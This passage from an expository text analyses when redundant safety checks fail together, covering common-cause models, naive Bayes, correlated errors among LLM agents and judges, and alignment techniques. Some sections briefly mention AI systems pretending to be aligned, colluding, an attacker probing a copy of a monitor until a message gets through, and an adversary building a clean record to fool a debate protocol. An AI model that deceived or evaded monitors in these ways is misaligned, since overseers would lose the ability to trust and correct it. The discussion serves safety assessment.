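where PA\* and PB\* are the assessor's average values of pA and pB if there is no common fault. Since C has to be small for the system to be acceptable, they drop the factor (1 − C) and use the overall averages, PA and PB. Both changes can only raise the result:

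C + PA × PB

In their worked example, PA is 0.001, which random testing can support, and PB is 0.01, which is at the cautious end of the range they consider credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. They think that a probability as low as 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for common faults alone. But C also has to absorb any other dependence between the assessor's beliefs, so they use 10⁻⁵, the limit that UK guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. The result is

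0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

Half of this total comes from C, so better evidence about the channels has a limited effect. The textbook chapter uses 0.001 for PB and gets 0.000011, so a tenfold improvement in B reduces the total by less than half. If PA and PB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they have little idea what values assessors would choose in practice.

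### Can C absorb all the dependence?

Littlewood and Rushby consider two ways beliefs about the channels could be related. One is that some demands are intrinsically difficult. An assessor may see A fail more often on certain kinds of demand, but they argue that this should not affect confidence in B's perfection, because that confidence rests on evidence, such as a mechanically checked proof, that covers all demands alike. The other is a common fault, such as a shared mechanism or a misreading of the requirements. They conclude that this is the only sound reason for dependence.

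Even if they are right about the reason, a shared problem need not make failure certain. It may simply make both channels somewhat worse. Suppose an assessor thinks that the engineers understood the plant well with probability 0.95 and poorly with probability 0.05:

| Engineers' understanding | Probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.0105 | 0.105 | 0.0011 |
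| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000575 |

The averages of pA and pB are the same as in Littlewood and Rushby's example, but the average of their product is 0.0000575, nearly three times the 0.00002 that the formula gives with C = 0.00001. C + PA × PB is at least the average product only if C is at least the covariance of pA and pB, which is 0.0000475 here. An assessor who considered only faults that would disable both channels completely would have no reason to set C that high.

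The estimate of 0.00002 might still be conservative, because an imperfect B will probably not fail every time A does. If it failed on a third of the demands on which A fails, the true risk would be about 0.000019. But then the caution in one assumption would be offsetting an error in another, and the assessor would need evidence about how often an imperfect B fails when A does, which the worst-case assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

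An assessor can check the premise by asking whether they would become less confident that B is perfect if they learned that A's pfd was ten times what they had thought, and that no fault common to both channels was responsible. If so, C does not account for all of the dependence. Littlewood and Rushby concede that their method combines two different things, common-cause failure and dependence between beliefs, and they point to later work that does not assume independent beliefs.

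### When ordinary checks are nearly independent

Few checks are simple enough for anyone to claim they are perfect. For the rest, an assessor can argue at most that the failures are nearly independent given the value of a composite quantity Z.

The checks may work by different mechanisms. Nuclear plants often have channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. One channel may stop the reactor by dropping control rods, and another by adding a substance that absorbs neutrons. This helps if the conditions that disable one mechanism leave the other unaffected. To test whether this is so, engineers can trace each check back to its sensors, power supply and assumptions, and look for anything the checks share. They can also measure how each check performs as conditions vary. For two checks to be conditionally independent given Z, it is enough that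 one of them is equally reliable in all the conditions that occur at a given value of Z.

Evidence that the main parts differ is not enough. Littlewood and Rushby note that sensor processing can be a single point of failure for otherwise diverse systems. Their example is a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in sensor data. That software had no separately designed backup.

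Near independence is also more plausible if Z records the main influences that the checks share. The assessor can test this by adding another influence to Z and recalculating the joint failure probability. If Z records the weather, for example, the assessor could add the age of the equipment or the time of day. If the result barely changes, that is evidence that Z was already detailed enough, at least for the influences tested. In the earlier example with three checks, splitting bad conditions into moderate and extreme ones raised the joint failure probability by 75%, so the two original categories were too coarse. The test is most convincing when people who did not choose Z propose the extra influences, because they are more likely to think of something it leaves out.

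Finally, the influences that Z omits may be numerous and small, and what is bad for one check may not generally be bad for the others. Suppose two checks each fail with probability 0.01 on average. If a single hidden influence makes both probabilities 0 half the time and 0.02 the other half, the checks fail together with probability 0.0002, twice what the product rule gives. If 100 independent influences instead each raise or lower both probabilities by 0.0001, the probabilities can still range from 0 to 0.02, but the influences mostly cancel out, and the joint failure probability is only 1% above the product. If each influence were also as likely to push the two checks in opposite directions as in the same direction, the product rule would typically be off by about 0.1%.

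Small influences are less reassuring if their effects multiply, which may be more realistic for rare failures. Suppose that two checks each fail with probability 0.001 on average, and that each of 20 independent influences is equally likely to raise or lower the failure probability by 30% of its current value. If every influence affects both checks in the same direction, they fail together 1.09²⁰, or about 5.6, times as often as the product rule predicts. If half of the influences instead affect the checks in opposite directions, they fail together about 8% less often than it predicts. The influences are the same size in both cases, so the near-independence in the second case comes mainly from the lack of alignment.

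A list of the leftover influences, with an estimate of how each one affects each check, would be evidence for this lack of alignment. So would data showing that the checks' failure rates do not rise and fall together across sites and periods. The assumption is doubtful for influences such as tired staff, rushed schedules and poor maintenance, which rarely make any check more reliable.

### How near is near enough

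Suppose that, at every value z, the product of the individual failure probabilities differs from the true joint failure probability by at most ε:

|P(all fail given z) − p₁(z) × … × pₙ(z)| ≤ ε

The overall probability is an average over the values of Z, so if the error is at most ε for every value, the overall error is also at most ε. If the error exceeds ε for values of Z with total probability δ, the overall error is at most ε + δ, because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1.

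Researchers often measure near independence by comparing whole distributions. In *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences*, Kjærulff (2013) adds conditional independence assumptions to make large probability models small enough to compute with. He looks for assumptions that greatly simplify the model while keeping the approximate distribution close to the exact one. In his toy example, bronchitis causes coughing, and the model treats coughing, bronchitis and lung cancer as possible causes of shortness of breath. If each variable has five possible values, making coughing and lung cancer independent given the other two variables reduces the number of conditional probabilities needed from 520 to 220.

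Conditional mutual information is a common measure of the dependence that remains. For two checks, it is the average of

log [P(a and b given z) / (P(a given z) × P(b given z))]

over all values z and all combinations of outcomes a and b, weighted by how often they occur. It is zero exactly when the checks are conditionally independent. If I is its value, using natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that the independence assumption changes the probability of any event by at most

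ε = √(I / 2)

This is a limit on the absolute error, which may be far larger than the risk itself. Suppose two checks each fail with probability 0.001 at a given z, and their failures have a correlation of only 0.01. Then:

| | Product rule | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| At least one fails | 0.001999 | 0.001989 |
| Both hold | 0.998001 | 0.998011 |

The absolute error is about 0.00001 in every row. The product rule overstates the risk by about 0.5% if both checks must hold, which hardly matters, but understates it by a factor of 11 if one is enough. For two checks that each fail with probability p and have correlation ρ, this factor is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so with a positive correlation the product rule is accurate to within a factor of two only if ρ is no larger than about p. For checks that fail once in a thousand occasions, the correlation must be at most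 about 0.001, which is far too small to notice in most data.

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit here. The mutual information in this example is only about 0.000016, but the resulting ε is about 0.003. Two checks cannot fail together more often than either fails alone, which already gives a tighter limit of 0.001. For the inequality to guarantee an error of no more than 10⁻⁶, the mutual information would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻¹². Showing this from data would be impractical, because even independent checks produce an estimated mutual information of about 1/(2N) by chance in a sample of N occasions, and this falls to 2 × 10⁻¹² only when N is about 250 billion.

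When a system needs only one check to work, it is better to limit the relative error. If, at every z, the failure of one check makes the other at most r times as likely to fail, the true joint failure probability is at most r times the estimate that assumes conditional independence. An assessor who can justify r = 3 can use three times that estimate as an upper bound. Justifying it requires evidence of how often one check fails when the other has failed, because a low correlation across all occasions is not enough.

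### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

People who defend an independence assumption can point to its success in machine learning. A naive Bayes classifier assigns cases to categories, such as patients to diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it multiplies the diagnosis's overall probability by the probability of each of the patient's symptoms given that diagnosis, as if the symptoms were independent once the diagnosis is known. It then chooses the diagnosis with the highest product.

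The assumption is usually wrong, since symptoms of the same disease often occur together, yet the method works well. *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews evidence for the common belief that the method often does better than more sophisticated ones. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) compares it with three leading methods of the time on 28 data sets. The method was more accurate than a decision-tree program on 19 and less accurate on 9. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 76.2% to 77.6% for the other three methods.

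These data sets were not unusually free of dependence. Domingos and Pazzani measured how strongly pairs of features depended on each other within each category, and found that the average dependence explained no more than 4% of the variation in the classifier's advantage over any of the other methods. (They did not measure dependence among three or more features, because the data were too sparse.)

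Domingos and Pazzani explain the classifier's success by distinguishing between choosing the right category and giving the right probability. Suppose that a case belongs to one category with probability 0.51 and to another with probability 0.49, but the classifier gives the first a probability of 0.99. That estimate is badly wrong, but the classifier still chooses the more likely category. They score decisions by zero-one loss, which counts only whether the choice was right, so the false confidence doesn't affect the score.

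One of their examples has a feature that appears twice under different names, so the classifier counts the same evidence two times. We can restate it in terms of safety tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The result of test A alone would make it 90% likely to be safe, and the result of test B alone would make it only 20% likely. If the two tests are independent given the true state, the probability that the system is safe is

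(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

Counting A's result twice raises this to about 0.95. Either way, the system is more likely to be safe than not, so a classifier would make the right choice, but the stated risk falls from 31% to 5%. If B's result alone had made the system only 5% likely to be safe, double counting would also have changed the decision, because the classifier would give a probability of safety of 0.81 when the correct value is 0.32. Such reversals are fairly uncommon. If the two single-test probabilities were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, double counting would change the choice in about 10% of cases.

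Safety decisions usually depend on whether the probability of failure is below a limit, not on which category is more likely. Starting a reactor, for example, may require a risk of no more than one in 100,000. Naive Bayes tends to get the probability itself wrong. Patterson (2001) warns in the lecture notes *Naive Bayes* that the method's probabilities are often unrealistically close to 0 or 1. The record of these classifiers is therefore good evidence that an independence assumption can help to rank options or identify the most likely explanation of an alarm, but it does not support a numerical claim about a rare failure.

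The classifiers may even do best where the calculated probabilities are least reliable for safety. Rish's *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier* found good performance in simulations when the features had low entropy, meaning that their values were highly predictable. The results of a reliable check have low entropy because it nearly always works. But dependence that is almost invisible among such results can multiply the joint failure probability, as the correlation of 0.01 showed.

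Multiplying many estimates can also produce a large error even if the independence assumption is true. *Multiplication of Learned Probabilities is Dangerous*, a blog post about these classifiers, points out that small errors in the individual probabilities can quickly accumulate in the product. For example, if an assessor underestimates the failure probability of each of ten independent checks by 20%, the product is too low by a factor of more than nine.

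### A best guess that later arguments can overturn

Independence can also be defended as a starting point. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) consider how to estimate mathematical quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. They propose that when we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we presume independence and estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). If we later notice a connection, we revise the estimate. Mathematicians often use this idea informally, and the three aim to find precise rules for it.

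The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But the events are dependent. For example, if x is a prime greater than 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%, and the corrected estimate appears to agree with the numerical data.

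The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. Presuming independence again gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probability of 1 accounts for chance, such as a run of numbers that happens to contain few primes, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a reason to revise the calculation.

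A small logic circuit shows how a shared input can mislead the default. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of its two AND gates does. Calculating as if every gate's inputs were independent gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8, and so gives the output a probability of

(3/8) × (5/8) + (5/8) × (3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47

The two gates share an input, which makes them strongly correlated, so they disagree less often than this. The true probability is 2/8, or 0.25.

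The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Christiano and colleagues quote, has a second rule. If there is an obvious correlation but no reason to suspect others, we should treat the events as conditionally independent given whatever causes the correlation. An assessor follows the same rule when they choose a composite quantity for a set of safety checks and treat the failures as independent given that quantity. The result is a reasonable next estimate, which can itself be revised.

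The presumption of independence may not apply to redundant safety checks. Christiano and colleagues justify it by arguing that, without further information, we have no reason to guess a positive correlation rather than a negative one. We do have a reason for separately written programs, because the experiments found many more joint failures than independence predicts, and variation in difficulty explains why. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which builds on the earlier paper, proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An assessor who multiplies the failure probabilities of two such programs can predict the direction of the error before seeing any data, so the product is not a best guess by this standard.

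Revising the estimate in response to sound arguments can make it worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of three unknown numbers, each equal to +1 or −1. The best initial estimate of the sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate is now further off. They add that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A developer seeking approval for a system could therefore present only the considerations that reduce the estimated risk, and all of them might be correct.

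Even an unbiased best guess would not be a bound, because it may be too low as often as it is too high, and a conservative estimate must not be too low. For rare failures, the product rule can also underestimate by much more than it can overestimate. If two checks each fail with probability 0.001, the product rule puts the probability that both fail at 0.000001, while the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. The product can therefore be too high by at most one in a million, but too low by nearly one in a thousand.

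Because of this imbalance, multiplying the checks' failure probabilities can understate the risk even when the assessor has no idea whether the dependence is positive or negative. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the two checks never fail together and a 50% chance that their failures have a correlation of 0.01. The joint failure probability is 0 in the first case and 0.000011 in the second, so the average is 0.0000055, more than five times the product.

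## Shared causes of violation

When two checks fail together more often than the product rule predicts, it is usually because a single condition defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The conditional independence assumption can still hold if the composite quantity includes that condition, because the averaging formula then accounts for it. Violations come from shared causes that the composite leaves out.

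### How a composite misses a shared cause

Suppose an assessor treats two shutdown channels as independent given the severity of the emergency. The electronics for both channels are in one room, and on a hot day the air conditioning breaks down. Both channels may now fail as easily in a mild emergency as in a severe one. The assessor could not learn this from the emergency itself, and might not learn it from the plant's records if they contain only the building's average temperature.

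A gap in a shared specification is harder to find, because people often work out the composite from that specification. If engineers rate an emergency by counting the listed hazards it involves, a hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the rating, and both channels ignore it. Testing may not reveal the gap if the testers take the right answers from the same document, because they will then record both channels' wrong responses as correct.

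Channels with different designs can still depend on the same people. A technician who misreads a gauge may miscalibrate two sensors in one visit. Shared training data can have a similar effect on AI systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that generative models write, review and attack, and argues that a flaw in the models' shared blind spot will enter during writing and survive both review and attack. A composite that describes the software, such as its complexity, contains no information about the reviewers' training data.

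Several checks may also depend on the same belief about how a system works. Suppose three checks each fail with probability 0.01 if the belief is true and 0.5 if it is false, and the assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that it is false. If the checks are independent in each case, all three fail with probability 0.98 × 0.01³ + 0.02 × 0.5³, or about 0.0025, while the product of their marginal probabilities is about 0.000008. The belief has the same truth value on every demand, so no grouping of past occasions can separate the two cases.

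The same problem can affect whole arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that combining independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each argument has flaws. But two arguments that rest on the same false belief would not be independent in this sense, even if their evidence looked very different.

Selection can defeat several checks even when none of them is faulty. Suppose an unsafe design passes each of two tests with probability 0.1, independently, so 1% of unsafe designs pass both. A developer whose design fails makes changes that leave it unsafe, and tries again. If results are independent across versions, the chance that some version passes both tests within 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. An attacker can do the same by trying hundreds of messages on a copy of a monitoring system and sending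 only one that gets through. A composite that describes the final design or message, but not the number of attempts before it, omits the selection.

### The beta-factor model

Nobody can list every shared cause in advance, so nuclear risk analysts add an allowance for the ones they have not listed. The simplest version is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's failures comes from a cause that hits every check in the group, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n checks fails with probability p, then for two or more checks

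P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the results are:

| Number of checks | Product rule | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0000509 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000500 |

The second check reduces the risk about twentyfold, whereas the product rule predicts a thousandfold reduction. The third reduces the remaining risk by less than 2%, and further checks cannot bring it below βp, which is 0.00005. With two checks, halving the independent failures of each would reduce the risk by only about 1%, whereas halving β would nearly halve it.

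The beta-factor model assumes conditional independence, with a composite that records only whether the common cause has occurred. The term βp plays the same role as the probability C of a common fault in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, and it accounts for nearly all of the result for the same reason.

The model's main simplification is that a common cause disables either every check or none. The alpha-factor model also allows for causes that disable only some of them. It uses αₖ, the fraction of failure events in which exactly k checks fail. Suppose a group of three checks has 1,000 failure events, of which 950 involve one check, 30 involve two and 20 involve all three. That makes 950 + 60 + 60 = 1,070 individual failures, or 1.07 per event. If each check fails with probability 0.001, there are 0.003 individual failures per demand on average, so a failure event occurs with probability 0.003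 / 1.07, or about 0.0028.

All three checks fail in 2% of these events, so the probability that all three fail is about 0.000056. A given pair fails in 3% of the events, which includes the 2% where all three checks fail and another 1% where only that pair fails. The probability that both checks in a pair fail is therefore about 0.000084. Adding the third check reduces the risk by a third, which the beta-factor model could not have predicted.

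The Marshall–Olkin model is more general still. It gives every possible group of checks its own independent source of shocks, each of which disables all the checks in that group. For two checks, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the rates of shocks that disable only one check, and λ₁₂ the rate of shocks that disable both. Then

P(both still work at time t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂)t)

Multiplying the two separate survival probabilities would count the shared shocks twice and give exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + 2λ₁₂)t), which is lower than the true probability that both checks survive. Because shocks can only do harm, the checks are associated in Esary and colleagues' sense, so the product rule cannot overstate the probability that all of them fail. The drawback is having to estimate 7 rates for three checks and 1,023 for ten.

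Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC. Analysts read reports of equipment failures and judge how many similar components failed in each event, whether they failed close together in time, and whether one cause was responsible. If a component had deteriorated but still worked, they give partial weight to the possibility that it would have failed. The laboratory then combines the counts with a prior distribution to estimate alpha factors for different components and group sizes. The estimates depend partly on judgement even though they draw on decades of operation, a history that a new kind of check lacks.

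### Two agents and one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, measured the effect of a shared cause in AI agents by varying how much two agents had in common. Their August 2026 preprint reports a preregistered experiment with 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent handed work to another as part of a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking names against a watchlist. Ordinary code, rather than another language model, decided whether each agent had broken a hard rule.

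The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized language model. For 6,000 missions the second agent ran the same model. For another 6,000 it ran Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same vendor, and for the rest it ran Gemma 3 12B, from a different vendor:

| Second agent | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 |
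| Same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. They failed together on 36.3% of all missions, compared with 14.6% if their failures had been independent. Each mission required both agents to succeed, so this dependence made success more common. Both succeeded on 60% of missions, whereas the product rule gives 38%. But if the second agent were used as a backup for the first, assuming independence would greatly underestimate how often both fail.

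A bad handover could explain some of the joint failures, since the second agent had to work with what the first produced. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because in smaller experiments where the agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output, the failures of two copies of one model were again more strongly related than those of two different models. One of these experiments also included a pair of agents that ran the same model in all three conditions. The dependence between them did not change detectably in any of fifteen comparisons, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the runs produced the main result.

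How much changing the model helped depends on how one measures dependence. One measure is the overlap, the share of missions with at least one failure on which both agents failed. It fell from 90% to 74% with another model from the same vendor, but only to 79% with a model from a different vendor. This difference does not show that using a second vendor increased the dependence, because the smaller model from the same vendor failed more often, on 51% of missions compared with 37% for the other vendor's model, and its many solo failures lowered the overlap.

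Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that several common measures, including overlap and ordinary correlation, depend on the marginals in this way. If one check fails 10% of the time and another fails 50% of the time, the overlap cannot exceed 20% and the correlation cannot exceed 0.33, even if the second check fails every time the first does.

The researchers therefore also used the odds ratio, which is the number of joint failures times the number of joint successes, divided by the product of the two solo-failure counts. Doubling both numbers in any row or column of the two-by-two table leaves this ratio unchanged. It was about 784 for the same model, 131 for different models from the same vendor, and 107 for models from different vendors. The last two figures are not significantly different, so switching vendors did not clearly lower the ratio more than switching models within a vendor. This went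 against one of their preregistered hypotheses. They disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data.

The odds ratio can also mislead someone choosing a backup. When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time if it used the same model, 97% if it used the smaller model from the same vendor, and 87% if it used the other vendor's model. The smaller model had the weaker association but would have been the worst backup, because it failed so often.

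The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. It tested only one alternative model from each vendor, and those models differed from the first model in ability as well as in training. All the main runs used mid-sized models and took place within about four hours. In an additional run with Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, as the first agent, both agents failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The odds ratio was higher than for two copies of the same model, but Bhardwaj and colleagues caution against comparing the odds ratios because the failure rates differ so much. The additional run shows that dependence can persist when failures are rare, but it doesn't show that the two models had more in common.

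### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged across pairs of models. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%.

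These percentages describe which mistakes the models make, not how often both are wrong, so they do not give a joint failure probability. They matter most for systems that treat agreement as evidence, because matching wrong answers look like confirmation, whereas someone may notice an error if the models disagree.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Public information about the models would not always have revealed this dependence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

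Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later examined whether the difficulty of the question accounts for such dependence, using nine models from seven families. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and sorted 1,000 items into three bands of difficulty by how much those people disagreed. If the models had been independent within each band, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

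Kohli attributes only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy to shared difficulty, or 14% with ten bands instead of three. Human disagreement is therefore a poor composite for these models. This does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who define difficulty as the proportion of the relevant population that fails on an input. People may find a sentence easy that most models get wrong. For instance, on the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were predicting a contradiction where people saw none.

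Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models performed, and still found strong dependence among leading models. When choosing the better of two responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Among six leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.465 before adjusting for difficulty and 0.467 after. The correlation was about as high between models from different providers as among three models from Google.

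*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. It lists several possible explanations, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them. If disputed reference answers account for part of the correlation, some of the judgments counted as shared errors are not errors.

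Researchers often summarise such dependence as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the actual panel. For Kohli's nine models it was 2.2. Because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows, adding judges with the same average correlation could not have raised it above 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found values of about 2.0 to 2.2 on three language tasks, even with 32 judges.

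The effective number can make rare joint failures seem less likely than they are. In the beta-factor example, the two checks' failures have a correlation of about 0.05, so the formula gives an effective number of 1.9 independent checks. Yet both checks fail together about 51 times as often as independent checks would. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

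### Conditions that defeat several alignment techniques

No failure data of this kind exist for future AI systems, so researchers can only reason about which conditions would defeat which safeguards. Dung and Mai (2026) do this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for seven techniques meant to keep highly capable AI systems from causing harm.

Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), from another AI system (RLAIF) or from a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification builds up a system's abilities from tasks that a person has broken into smaller ones, and Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. For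 each technique, Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven conditions might make it fail:

| Condition | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in development | 4 | 0 |
| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
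| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The most widely shared problem is dangerous generalisation, as when a system behaves well in training but not in new situations. Only Scientist AI avoids it. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions, so combining them would add much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly affects both.

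The table records expert judgement, not measurement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Some entries could easily change. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception, but their discussion says that systems trained this way may be prone to it. A mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a condition, so it does not show how likely two techniques are to fail together. The conditions also may not be independent of each other. A sudden jump in ability might make deception more likely, so two techniques could fail together even if they share no marks.

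### Why testing each check alone is not enough

Separate tests of the checks will not reveal a shared cause that assessors have not thought of. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* illustrates this with a form of AI debate in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. One way to make the result robust is to have the prover supply several pieces of evidence for each smaller claim and take a majority vote, but the mathematical guarantee assumes that errors in the evidence are independent.

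Suppose there are eleven pieces of evidence, each wrong with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.0003. Now suppose that all eleven rely on the same hidden assumption, which is false with probability 0.1, and that they have no other source of error. Each piece is still wrong with probability 0.1, so a judge who tests the pieces separately will get the same results as before. But the majority is now wrong with probability 0.1, and adding more pieces that rely on the same assumption would not reduce that probability.

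The post presents this total blind spot as the worst case, though its author has not had the argument checked by a specialist in debate. A partial blind spot can be worse for a majority vote. Suppose a hidden condition occurs with probability 0.183 and makes a random six of the eleven pieces wrong. Each piece is still wrong with probability 0.1 (0.183 × 6/11), but the majority is wrong 18.3% of the time, compared with 10% for the total blind spot. The correlation between two pieces is only 0.44, compared with 1 for the total blind spot. The main point stands because neither blind spot changes any piece's marginal probability of error.

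The effect of a hidden dependence on the whole debate is less clear. Buhl and colleagues note that this kind of debate returns no answer, rather than a false one, if the result is too sensitive to small errors in the estimates. That failure would make the method less useful without directly making it unsafe.

To find a shared cause, testers have to run the checks on the same cases and count joint failures. If a blind spot were as common as the one in the debate example, all eleven pieces would be wrong on about a tenth of the test questions, so a short test would reveal it. More reliable checks need much longer tests. In the beta-factor example, the common cause occurs once in 20,000 demands on average, so testers would need about 60,000 joint demands for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

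Even a long joint test reveals only the causes that vary during the test. If every test takes place in one building, with one power supply and one version of the specification, the results show little about what would happen if any of these were at fault. An adversary may also choose when the dependence appears. The debate post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, but adds that a patient adversary could first build a clean record.

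### What imperfect diversity is still worth

An assessor can reject the product rule and still favor redundancy, because a second check can reduce risk even when both checks share a cause of failure. In the beta-factor example, the second check removes about 95% of the risk, and with β at 0.2 it would remove about 80%. Redundancy also helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the programs' failures were far from independent.

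The benefit of a backup can also be small. In the 18,000-mission experiment, the first copy of one model failed on 39.4% of missions and both copies failed on 36.3%, so using the second copy as a backup would have removed at most 8% of the failures. Using the other vendor's model as the backup would have removed 13%. Some of these joint failures may have come from the handover, so a backup that worked from the original task might do better.

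Panels of AI judges have mixed results. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied automated labelling for online shops with 21 judge configurations, which amounted to only 2.6 effective votes. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so in this case a new family added more than a new prompt for the same model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three medical models behaved more like their average member than like a safer version of the best one. In many of the groups' high-risk errors, all three models gave the same wrong answer.

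A less accurate check may add more to a group than a better one if it avoids failures that the other checks share. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* similarly reports that replacing one or two of the six most accurate judges on a panel with judges ranked fifteenth or lower could improve both the panel's accuracy and its effective size. This was because the strong judges largely repeated each other's mistakes.

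How a system combines its results also affects whether it can use its diversity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. For 98.4% of them, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A protection system that shuts down a reactor whenever any one channel detects danger avoids this problem, because the other channels cannot outvote a correct detection, but it will have more false alarms.

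## Bounds that need no joint distribution

An assessor who suspects a shared cause but cannot identify it has no good way to choose a composite quantity. They can still bound the risk by taking the worst case among all joint distributions that agree with the known figures. If they know only the marginal probabilities, this gives two simple inequalities, which were implicit in George Boole's nineteenth-century work and which Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in the twentieth century.

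### The worst arrangement of failures

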